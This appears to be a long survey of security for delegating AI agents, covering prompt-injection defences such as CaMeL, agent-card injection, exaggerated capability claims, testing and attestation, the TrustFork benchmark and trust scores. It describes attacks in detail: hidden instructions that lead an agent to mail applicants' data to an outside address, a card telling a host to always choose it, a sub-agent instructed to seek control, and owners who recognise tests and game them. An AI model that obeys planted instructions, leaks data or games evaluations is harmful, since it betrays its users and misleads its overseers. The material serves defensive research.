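In CaMeL, an instruction hidden in a briefing can corrupt the isolated model's summary of it, but can't add a step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes this pattern by giving the isolated model tools too, and restricting those tools once the model has read untrusted data.

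The main drawback is that the planning model has to write the program before R replies. If the briefing mentions a new tariff, F can look up the company's exposure to it only if the program already has a branch for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks had this cause. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't get the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or asset instead, and the program continued anyway. In the same way, F might mail the treasurer last quarter's outlook.

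Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because the undefended agent is allowed to act without supervision, whereas a careful company would require a person's approval. Without any approvals, their undefended agent on o3-mini completed 24.3 percent of tasks. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, hides untrusted text from the planner and completed 50.1 percent. A version whose planner also knew the security rules, and so could account for them when planning, completed 59.1 percent.

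Better models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL protection. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. That is still a large drop, but F's company may find it worth accepting to protect a ledger, since a model's low attack rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that it will resist attackers who adapt.

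CaMeL's labels can also miss some of R's influence. Suppose F's program pays supplier A if the briefing is optimistic and supplier B otherwise. Both names come from the treasurer, so the recipient may keep a trusted label even though R's text determined which supplier got the money. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that follow data but not such branches are insufficient for some plans. It also shows that a refusal can leak private data the isolated model read if an attacker can see the contents of the blocked request. In the same example, showing only which tool the software refused is safe.

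Abdelnabi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The dual-model pattern assumes a trusted request contains enough information to plan the work, but negotiating agents have to respond to each other's proposals. If R legitimately asks which of two reports F wants, F's original program may not contain an answer. A company could allow a few such questions in a fixed form and leave the rest to the treasurer.

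### When the text reaches another agent

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. A database record contained a hidden instruction. The orchestrator kept that text from its own planning model but pasted the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model received the hidden instruction and sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

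F could make the same mistake by asking the company's mail agent to "send this summary" and pasting R's text below. R's text would then carry F's authority. Lupinacci and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in older models, and the GPT-5.2 team shows that it still exists.

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy from Peters-Gill and colleagues, divides each request between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any request whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The data keep their labels when they move to the next agent. Across 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own protection, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra step reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the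 two strongest models.

F's company can require its own sub-agents to keep data and instructions apart. It can't check whether R does the same when dealing with S, but F's safety doesn't depend on that, because F's interpreter treats everything from R as untrusted.

### Choosing an exception

| Exception | What a hostile R can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| F reads the answer and loses authority | Mislead F and whoever reads F's report | No payments or outside mail without approval |
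| R answers in a fixed form | Supply false values | Someone must design the form, and explanations don't fit |
| An isolated model reads the answer | Spoil the summary or influence which planned branch F takes | F can't change its plan in response to the answer |

F may not need an exception for the treasurer's briefing. It can deliver R's document unread, since the treasurer is the one who wants it. The only drawback is that F can't help summarize the document, but an isolated model can do that if the treasurer wants a summary. F needs R's findings in its own context only for open-ended work, such as comparing them with the company's plans, and it can do that in a separate session that can't make payments or send anything.

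### Agent cards as untrusted text

The dual-model pattern doesn't automatically protect F from Keysight's attack. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that hide instructions in them. CaMeL's planning model also reads tool descriptions before it writes its program. If F's software adds R's agent card to those descriptions, a stranger's text reaches the model that the pattern is supposed to protect.

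F's company should therefore treat the card like any other message from R. Ordinary software can read the address and the protocol features, which have a predictable format, and someone at the company can write the description of R that F's planning model sees. Writing descriptions by hand is practical for a few regular delegatees, but not for an agent that looks for new ones while it works. Such an agent could have an isolated model sort cards into a fixed list of skills, which would remove instructions but not exaggerated claims.

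A signed card doesn't solve this problem. Unit 42 recommends signatures because they make impersonation harder, but acknowledges that an attacker can still subvert an agent the company trusts. R's owner could also sign a card that contains hidden instructions.

### Confirmation by a person

Unit 42 considers a person's approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, if it's given through a separate channel that the model can't influence. Before F pays anyone, the software would pause and send a notification to the treasurer's phone. The notification should take the recipient and amount from the payment request itself, because a description written by F could repeat whatever R told it.

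This would have stopped the purchase of 10 shares, but probably not the leak of the user's history, which happened over many ordinary replies. Unit 42's other proposals are more relevant to the leak. One is to show the user what the agents are doing in real time. Another is to compare each message from the remote agent with the original request and end the conversation if it strays. A request to buy shares is easy to distinguish from a request for news, but a clever question about the user's investments could seem relevant to a market briefing.

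Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where users who see too many prompts start approving them without much thought. They also note that attackers may try to manipulate the information in the prompt, and suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which the attacker can't change. For F, a notification could show that the new account number came from R's briefing and not from the company's supplier records. The treasurer will probably read such a warning carefully if it appears once a month, but much less carefully if it appears with every payment.

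## Advertised skill and actual skill

Keeping instructions out of R's agent card still leaves F's company to decide whether to believe what R's owner claims in it.

### What cards and tool descriptions leave out

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field in version 1 of the A2A card. For each skill, the owner must give an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may add example requests and file formats. Each skill should be something the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for how likely success is, the kinds of request the agent handles badly, the evidence behind the claim or the date of the last test. The card has a version number, but R's owner decides when to change it and could replace R's model without doing so.

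An MCP tool description has the same gaps. F learns from it what a tool is for and how to call it. The tool's owner can add four hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. These hints cover risk, not accuracy. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reminds developers that hints from an untrusted server can be lies. A success-rate field wouldn't help much by itself, because an owner could enter any number.

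### Winning tasks with an exaggerated card

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows what can happen when an agent chooses a delegatee by its card. The security firm's tester set up a host agent and four dummy agents, then asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars. One of the four was a currency converter, and another, RogueAgent, had a card with the claims that it could do everything really well and that the host should always pick it. The host acknowledged in its reasoning that the converter was the directly relevant agent, but chose RogueAgent for its "general superiority and priority".

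The agent that wins a task receives the user's data and can return any answer, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. However, the test asked an unnamed model a single question. The card also combined a boast with an instruction, so the test can't show whether the boast alone would have been enough.

Exaggerated cards also exist outside the laboratory. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein with "94.7% accuracy" and a statement that it should be the top recommendation. The judges read the cards but didn't test the agents, so some of the 282 agents with benign cards may well perform poorly.

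Software can filter out some of this. In the same study, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Such a filter detects boastful wording but can't verify whether a modestly worded claim is true.

### The market for lemons

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that unverified claims do more damage than a few badly chosen agents. The argument adapts George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones, or "lemons". Applied to agents, it goes like this:

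1. Quality is hidden. F can see R's card but not how often R is right.
2. Claims are free. The owner of an agent that is right 55 percent of the time can publish the same card as the owner of one that is right 92 percent of the time.
3. The cards therefore carry no information about quality. If some wording earned more trust, every owner would use it. F can only give all agents that list a skill the same, average level of trust.
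4. Reliability earns no premium. An owner who pays for a better model and careful testing gets the same work at the same price as one who doesn't.
5. Owners of good agents stop paying for quality or leave the market. The average falls, which drives out more of them.

Mittal proves a version of this for a market with two types of agent. The paper reports no new measurements. In its simulation, half the agents start out reliable and almost none remain so after a few rounds. Mittal chose the success rates of 55 and 92 percent and didn't query any language model, so the simulation illustrates the proof but isn't evidence about real agents.

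### How well the premises hold

MCP and A2A don't penalize false claims about an agent's skills. A firm with a brand, a contract and customers who can demand refunds has more to lose by making them. R's owner is such a firm, but the owner of an anonymous agent in a public directory may not be.

The assumption that callers can't check results fits some parts of a briefing much better than others, and Mittal's own remedies depend on at least some tasks having answers that a caller can check. F can compare R's exchange rates with the central bank's, and after a few months the company will know how many of R's forecasts came true. It will have more trouble finding out whether R's explanation of a falling market is correct, or what R left out. Economists call services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them "credence goods", and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information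 Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for them with GPT-5.1 agents as both experts and customers.

The model also assumes that owners know how good their agents are, but agents often misjudge their own ability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each of three models estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model had completed a programming task correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77 percent, but its true success rate was 22 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 gave estimates that were also far too high. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. But an owner who lets an agent write its own card could easily publish a false claim in good faith.

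*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds agents overconfident, but suggests that their confidence is still useful for ranking tasks. Kaddour and colleagues, however, found that models reviewing finished work distinguished successes from failures only slightly better than chance. Telling the models to look for bugs first reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

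Good agents may stay even if all the premises hold. Mittal shows that they stay as long as the average price is better than what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose half the agents are right 92 percent of the time and half 55 percent, and customers pay one cent per percentage point of expected reliability. Every agent then earns 73.5 cents per task. Good agents will stay if they could earn 70 cents elsewhere, but if they could earn 80 cents they will leave, and the price will fall to 55 cents.

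The owners who remain still have no reason to improve their agents if reliability pays only through what customers believe. In practice, the agents may improve for other reasons. R's owner might also use R for its own research and want it to be reliable there, or its supplier might provide a better model unasked.

Buyers may also fail to adjust to average quality in the way Akerlof's theory expects. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave 330 people a series of questions to answer themselves or hand to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15 percent. Without information about the systems, people used them too little when three of the ten were lemons and too much when nine were.

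Showing each system's accuracy score helped enough to offset doubling the number of lemons, even though a third of the lemons also had high scores. When six in ten systems were lemons, a high score raised the chance that a system was good from 40 to 67 percent. This suggests that imperfect information about quality can help a lot, but the experiment doesn't show whether good sellers would leave, because the sellers and prices were fixed.

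The argument seems right that a card alone gives F no good reason to prefer R to a worse agent. The prediction that the market will collapse is much more speculative, because only 310 cards were found on 36.1 million domains and so there is hardly a public market yet.

### Evidence, tests and reputation

Economics has three standard remedies for hidden quality, and Mittal proposes adding all three in a layer above MCP and A2A.

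One remedy is for good agents to back their claims with evidence. R's owner could state that R gets about 91 percent of market questions right on a named benchmark of a given size and date, and that its accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. The owner could add that these figures apply to version 3.2 and expire after thirty days. Mittal considers the evidence the most important part. An owner can easily make up a number, but it is hard to fake a result that others can reproduce.

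Some recent designs verify aspects of a skill other than how well the agent performs it. In *InterSAGE*, every skill in an agent's listing carries a signed credential that identifies who distributed the skill and confirms that the agent has the permissions it needs. In *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a sandboxed verifier agent compares a skill's documentation with its code before the skill enters a registry. These checks would expose a forged or misdescribed skill, but an agent could pass them and still give wrong answers half the time. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent registries, states that matching a request to an agent's description can't prove that the agent has the skill.

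The company can also test R. Suppose it asks R ten questions to which it knows the answers and requires nine correct. If R is right with probability r on each question independently, it passes with probability

P(pass) = r¹⁰ + 10 × r⁹ × (1 − r)

The table compares this with a longer test that has the same pass mark.

| True reliability | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
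| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 38% | under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | almost never |

A ten-question test is enough to reject most very bad agents, but not mediocre ones. The share of bad agents among those that pass also depends on the mix of candidates. If one candidate in ten is 95 percent reliable and the others are 60 percent reliable, nearly a third of those that pass will be from the less reliable group.

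Testing every new agent is expensive, so an independent party could test R once and issue an attestation, a signed statement of the result that R can show to every customer.

The remaining remedy is reputation, which the company or a wider network updates after each task. An agent's reputation has to expire. If R's owner replaces R's model, the old record describes an agent that no longer exists, so Mittal would discard the earlier evidence and test R again. But Mittal might not notice the change, because an owner who quietly switched to a cheaper model would have an incentive to keep the old version number. The company would therefore also need expiry dates on its records and occasional surprise tests.

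Miehling and colleagues ask how far trust earned on one task should carry over to another. If the company counts only R's record on Polish copper imports, it will almost never have enough evidence to delegate anything. If it counts everything R has ever done, it may give R work that R does badly. They leave this open, along with how to treat a new agent that has no record. A test is probably the best place to start with such an agent.

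### When honest claims pay

Mittal gives a condition under which these remedies work. Let g be the gain to an owner from having customers believe that a bad agent is good. Let c_H be what it costs a good agent to prove its skill, and c the extra cost for a bad agent to appear to do so. Customers can tell the two apart when

c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g

Proof of skill must be easy enough that skilled agents will bother to provide it, and hard enough to fake that unskilled agents won't find it worthwhile. If a skilled agent loses nothing by providing the proof, the condition becomes c > g, where c is what an agent loses by sustaining an overclaim and g is what it gains.

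Suppose each attempt at the ten-question test costs €5, and an agent may try again with new questions until it passes. An agent with 95 percent reliability needs 1.1 attempts on average, costing about €5.50. An agent with 60 percent reliability needs about 22, costing about €108. If a pass is worth €100 to an owner, only the more reliable agent is worth entering. If a pass is worth €1,000, both are worth entering, and the company needs a longer test or a limit on attempts.

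Reputation adds to the cost of overclaiming, because an agent that gets caught loses future income. Mittal estimates this loss at roughly

δ / (1 − δ) × q × g

where g is now the gain per period, q is the chance of getting caught in each period, and δ is the value of the next period's income relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss is 1.8g, which is enough to deter overclaiming by itself. With q = 0.05 it is only 0.45g. The loss also disappears if R's owner can drop the name and register the same agent under a new one.

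This theory relies on deterrence, so it applies best to owners who know they are overclaiming and only want to sell more. It won't deter owners who sincerely believe their inflated claims, though tests will still catch many of their agents. An attacker who runs R to collect customers' secrets might value a pass at far more than €1,000, and might also have an excellent agent that passes honestly.

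### Recognizable tests and dishonest attesters

A test measures everyday performance only if the agent treats it like everyday work. R's owner could send anything that looks like a test question to the best model available and use a cheap one for paying customers. Ten quiz questions from a new customer would be easy to recognize as a test.

The company could hide test questions among real requests. Asking R to estimate a figure that a statistics office will publish next week would work better than asking an old question with a known answer, because R searches the web and may find that answer. This is slower, since the company can't mark the estimate until the figure is published, and it tests R's forecasting more than its ability to explain.

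Attestation raises the further problem that R's owner could pay the attester for a good result. Mittal suggests several defences:

- The attester publishes a signed record of the test that others can repeat, so that nobody has to take its word for the result.
- It posts a bond, which it forfeits to a harmed customer if a repeat test shows that it inflated the score.
- All attestations go into a public log, so that false ones are easier to discover later.
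- Customers compare each attester's scores with their own experience and discount those that are consistently too generous.

If F's company trusts no attester, it can still run its own tests, which cost more, so a corrupt attester needn't make the system fail. Mittal concedes that collusion can be profitable until customers have seen enough results, and that customers can't tell from a log whether an attester picked the questions R happens to be good at. If nobody can test a skill reproducibly, customers must take the attester's word for it.

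The first defence also conflicts with the need to keep tests unrecognizable. If anyone can repeat a test, R's owner can practise on it. An attester could prevent this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards, but it would then need new questions for each round.

### How reliable a chain is

Even honest and accurate figures for each agent can give a misleading impression of the whole chain. Suppose S collects the right pages 85 percent of the time, R summarizes them correctly 85 percent of the time, and F does the same when it condenses R's briefing for the treasurer. If their errors are independent, the treasurer gets a correct result with probability

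0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

This assumes that any error spoils the result and that no later agent repairs it. If the company checks each step and fixes half of the errors, each step becomes 92.5 percent reliable and the chain about 79 percent.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, the three agents never fail on the same task, so their error rates add up to 45 percent and the chain is right 55 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same tasks, the chain is right 85 percent of the time. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable than simple multiplication suggests, but they are a serious problem when a company asks several agents the same question to check whether one of them is right.

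### Second opinions and shared errors

If three research agents are each right 85 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single agent.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found something close to the second case in work much like R's. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily buy or sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for independent voters of the same skill. When all three made a call on the same stock, their calls were nearly always "buy", even after a fall in the market, so they were right or wrong together. This is an extreme case from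 a single market, and models may disagree more where they don't share such a bias.

Voting can do worse than choosing one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't tell which model is right.

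Choosing more diverse models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

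No method of voting or picking among models can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how common such questions are across 67 models. It found almost none on two multiple-choice tests, but some in open-ended mathematics and programming, and some when one of the two tests required free-form answers instead. A market briefing is much more like the open-ended tasks. Two research agents that read the same misleading web page may also repeat the same error, even if their models have nothing in common.

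Shared errors can also spoil the tests if an attester uses a language model to mark R's answers, because a model that shares R's misconception will mark the wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. The attester therefore needs reference answers from a source other than a similar model, such as published statistics.

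## Granting authority by identity label or trust score

Even with a good estimate of R's skill, F's company still has to decide how much R may do. It could base that limit on who R appears to be, on a score summarizing R's record, or on evidence from the task at hand. An orchestrator usually has only the identity label to go on before work begins.

### A benchmark with one risky sub-agent

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called TrustFork to study how labels affect authority. In each task, an orchestrator has a job to do in a computer workspace that it can inspect and change only through four sub-agents. One of them has a private instruction to ignore risks, carry out an attack or seek control of the work. The other three serve the user.

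The orchestrator sees a list of the four sub-agents. Depending on the task, the list hides their identities or shows each one's model, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The labels can be true or swapped. The orchestrator may have to consult two sub-agents or all four, or it may choose how many.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the workspace contained a poisoned cleanup script that deletes every cache directory. The family labels were reversed, so an outside sub-agent appeared to be from the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator let that sub-agent run the script, while the real family member only inspected it. Another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

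The benchmark has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, each combining an orchestrator model with a harness, the software that runs the model and carries its messages. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid.

When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0 percent of cases, averaged across the systems. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs in which authority persisted after contradiction, so the percentage seems to describe a small share of all runs. When the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 percent.

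### What changed with the labels

These figures come from the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

| Label shown | What Mao and colleagues measured | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | Risky response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | Risky sub-agent received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
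| Tier | Orchestrator called the risky sub-agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | Risky response governed what was done | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The near-tripling in the first row is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's figures. With true family labels, the risky sub-agent received work in 62.3 percent of tasks, but the orchestrator reportedly obtained that agent's response in only 25.9 percent. The two figures may cover different sets of tasks.

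The comparison also changes more than the labels. Each task uses one of four fixed line-ups of models, and both the line-up and the risky sub-agent's position can differ between the true-label and swapped-label versions. In one of the paper's examples, the risky sub-agent is D, the last on the list, under true labels and A, the first, under swapped ones. An orchestrator that tends to start at the top of the list would call it more often in the swapped version, whatever the labels were. It is still plausible that labels matter, given how easily an agent with a boastful card won work in LevelBlue's test, but TrustFork doesn't establish how much.

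Most of the scoring also relies on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Experts rescored 96 runs and agreed with the model 92.7 percent of the time on whether the risky sub-agent had kept its authority despite contradiction. The model could see the same labels as the orchestrator when it scored authority and outcomes, so the labels might have influenced its scores too. Ordinary code recorded which sub-agent the orchestrator called first and which responses came back, so those records don't have this problem.

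### Contradiction before and after the action

In tasks with at least one unsafe response, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice 63.8 percent of the time when they chose how many sub-agents to consult, and 33.5 percent when they had to consult all four. But the risk still spread in nearly as many of these tasks, with the share falling by only five percentage points. The extra responses often supported the risky one. The share of tasks with evidence supporting it rose from 39.0 to 64.5 percent, and the share with evidence contradicting it rose from 16.2 to 35.2 percent.

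Timing seems to matter more. When contradicting evidence arrived and the orchestrator changed its decision before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks, compared with 56.5 percent when it changed its decision later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases. Some of the early corrections may have come in easier tasks, but recovering a deleted file is harder than protecting it in the first place.

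The source of a correction may also matter. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3 percent of tasks after a contradiction from a sub-agent of another model family, compared with 24.0 percent after one from a sub-agent of the same family. But the orchestrator had also called the risky sub-agent first much more often in the same-family cases, so the groups already differed.

This suggests that F should get a second opinion on R's findings, preferably from an agent that runs on a different model, before drafting a payment based on them.

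### Differences between models and harnesses

The risky sub-agent kept its authority after contradiction in anywhere from 48.0 percent of cases, for Minimax-M3 under the OpenClaw harness, to 100 percent, for Kimi-K2.6 under OpenCode. The rate for GPT-5.6-Sol, the best system under OpenCode, was 48.6 percent. Within each model family, the cheaper model was worse at revising its decisions when new evidence arrived.

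Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rates of authority kept after contradiction, but they also had the two lowest harm scores under OpenCode, 12.6 and 13.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20.5. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score doesn't show that an orchestrator assigns authority well. That is right, but a company choosing an orchestrator would reasonably care about harm at least as much as about how well it assigns authority.

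The harness also affected how often the orchestrator could see a safer response. One was visible in 65.6 percent of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3 percent under a third harness called Pi, and 20.0 percent under OpenClaw. The harnesses ran different sets of models, which accounts for some of the gap. Within OpenClaw alone, the rate was 61.0 percent for GLM-5.2 and 7.0 percent for Minimax-M2.5.

### Hiding labels, proving them and checking first

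Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. One hides the labels. Another, identity attestation, keeps them and proves that each sub-agent really runs the stated model. The last requires a read-only check before any change to the workspace. The harm scores were:

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
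| Identity attested | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

No defence reduced harm under all three harnesses. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, including the orchestrator's awareness of risks, but final harm was slightly higher under two harnesses. The results come from a single model, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

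Attestation raised harm in all three, though barely under OpenClaw. It proves which model a sub-agent runs, but the risky sub-agent is dangerous because of its instructions, which attestation doesn't cover. F's company still needs to know that a message comes from R, so that it can revoke the right permissions and send complaints to the right firm, but it shouldn't give R more authority for proving its identity.

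The sub-agent that wants to make a change also performs the check before action, so a risky sub-agent can satisfy the rule by looking at a file and then make the change. An independent check would be more useful, but probably slower. Even the self-check raised the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Graduated authority

A score based on an agent's record should be more informative than a label. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which permissions rise and fall with trust. An agent with a low trust score can handle only small transactions and needs a person's oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. An agent with a good score can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but high-stakes work requires a new permission for each task, whatever the score. If the score drops suddenly, the system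 cancels the agent's active tokens along the whole delegation chain.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. By default, an agent needs at least 700 before others treat it as trusted. The software ignores any score that an agent reports about itself and looks up the agent's score in a registry instead. Policy compliance and security each count for 25 percent of the score, output quality for 20 percent, and efficient use of resources and collaboration for 15 percent each.

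If the score is a plain weighted average, high marks in some areas can offset a serious weakness in another. An agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else would score 750 and pass.

### The trust-vulnerability paradox

Tying permissions to trust can also create a weakness even when the trust score is accurate. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "trust-vulnerability paradox" for the claim that raising trust between agents helps them work together but also leads them to reveal and permit too much.

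Xu and colleagues ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios in which one agent, the custodian, holds confidential data and another asks for help. For example, a project manager's agent needs a team's total payroll cost, and the custodian should give the total without names or individual salaries. The researchers set the custodian's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often it disclosed more than the minimum. From the lowest trust level to the highest, excess disclosure rose from 5 to 71 percent for Llama-3-8B, from 12 to 50 percent for DeepSeek, and from 5 to 41 percent for GPT.

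This result follows partly from the design, because Xu and colleagues defined higher trust as loosening the custodian's checks and adding detail to its answers. The other half of the paradox, that trust improves task success, has weak support. The success rates they report for Llama are identical to its disclosure rates, and the graph they cite for those success rates shows disclosure.

The experiment still gives reason for caution about graduated authority, which loosens checks in much the same way. If F tells R more as R's score rises, R's owner will learn more about the company even if R never asks for anything improper. F should therefore disclose only what the question requires, however well R has behaved. In the experiment, splitting the sensitive data among several custodians reduced Llama's disclosure rate at high trust from 71 to 38 percent, and adding a guardian agent reduced it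 to 36 percent.

### Granting by the weakest part of the record

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, aim to resolve the paradox by making authority depend mainly on the weakest part of an agent's record. They divide trust into five layers: whether the agent makes reliable claims, behaves well, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and complies with the institution's governance. Software then decides on each permission in four steps.

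1. For each layer ℓ, it keeps a count of passed checks, a, and a count of failed checks, b. Before adding a new result, it multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. A pass adds 1 to a, and a failure adds a penalty ω to b. Trust in the layer is T = a / (a + b). For an agent that passes a share ρ of its checks, this settles at

   T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

   With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks gets 0.75, and one that passes 30 percent gets 0.125.

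2. It lowers trust in layers that depend on a weak one. C, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly layer ℓ depends on an earlier layer k. The effective trust is

   E_ℓ = T_ℓ × the product, over all earlier layers k, of (1 − C_ℓk × (1 − T_k))

3. It combines the layers into one score:

   Φ = (Σ α_ℓ × E_ℓ^p)^(1/p)

The weights α add up to 1 and shift towards layers that have recently caused harm. The exponent p is negative, which pulls Φ towards the lowest layer.

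4. It grants a permission only if Φ reaches that permission's threshold and every layer that the permission specifically requires reaches its own threshold.

The software repeats this after every interaction, so an agent loses a permission when its trust falls too low.

Suppose R asks for permission to order paid reports at the company's expense. The threshold is 0.55 and p is −6, as in Nipu and colleagues' simulation, and no layer has a separate threshold. They don't state how strongly the layers depend on each other, so assume that the other four each depend on the first with C = 0.5, and that all five have equal weight. R passes 90 percent of its checks in every layer until its claims become unreliable. Then it passes only 30 percent of the checks on its claims, while its behaviour improves slightly, to 93 percent. Once trust has settled, the values are:

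| Layer | Trust before | Effective trust before | Trust after | Effective trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable claims | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Behaviour | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Each of the other three | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Combined score Φ | | 0.67 | | 0.16 |

R gets the permission at first but later loses it. The plain average of the five trust values afterwards is 0.64, so a rule using that average would have let R keep the permission. A rule based on behaviour alone would have trusted R more than before.

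Nipu and colleagues simulated one agent with this pattern of decline 400 times, using random pass and fail signals and no language model. The agent lost its permission after an average of 3.1 interactions. In 20,000 random tests, the score stayed within its proven bounds, which mainly confirms the algebra.

The agent's combined score must have been barely above the threshold before anything went wrong, so the speed of the revocation is not very reassuring. The agent had built up its record over 80 interactions, and the simulation discounted old evidence by only 1.5 percent at each step, so three interactions would lower trust in its claims only from 0.75 to about 0.68 on average. With the assumptions in the table, revocation would take about 14 interactions. An honest agent with a score that close to the threshold could lose its permission after a few unlucky checks, and Nipu and colleagues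 don't report how often honest agents were refused.

The method also assumes that the company has an informative check for every layer, but F's company has no such check on what R's owner does with its questions.

### Gaming the score

An agent can earn a high score on easy work. Suppose R answers 990 exchange-rate questions correctly and gets five of ten market explanations right. Its overall success rate is 99.5 percent, but its rate on explanations is only 50 percent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular kinds of work. This solves the problem in the example, although R's owner could still pick the easiest jobs within each kind.

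An owner can also invent customers through a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities that appear independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which then vouch for one another until the agent looks like a popular service. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for this in agent registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. After the researchers removed feedback from suspicious reviewers, 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 percent of rated agents on the three blockchains studied had no feedback left, according to *AgentValve* (2026). Some of those reviewers may be genuine, since the researchers flagged them by signs such as shared funding. But the median cost of submitting a review on Ethereum was $0.055, so a thousand false ones would cost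 about $55.

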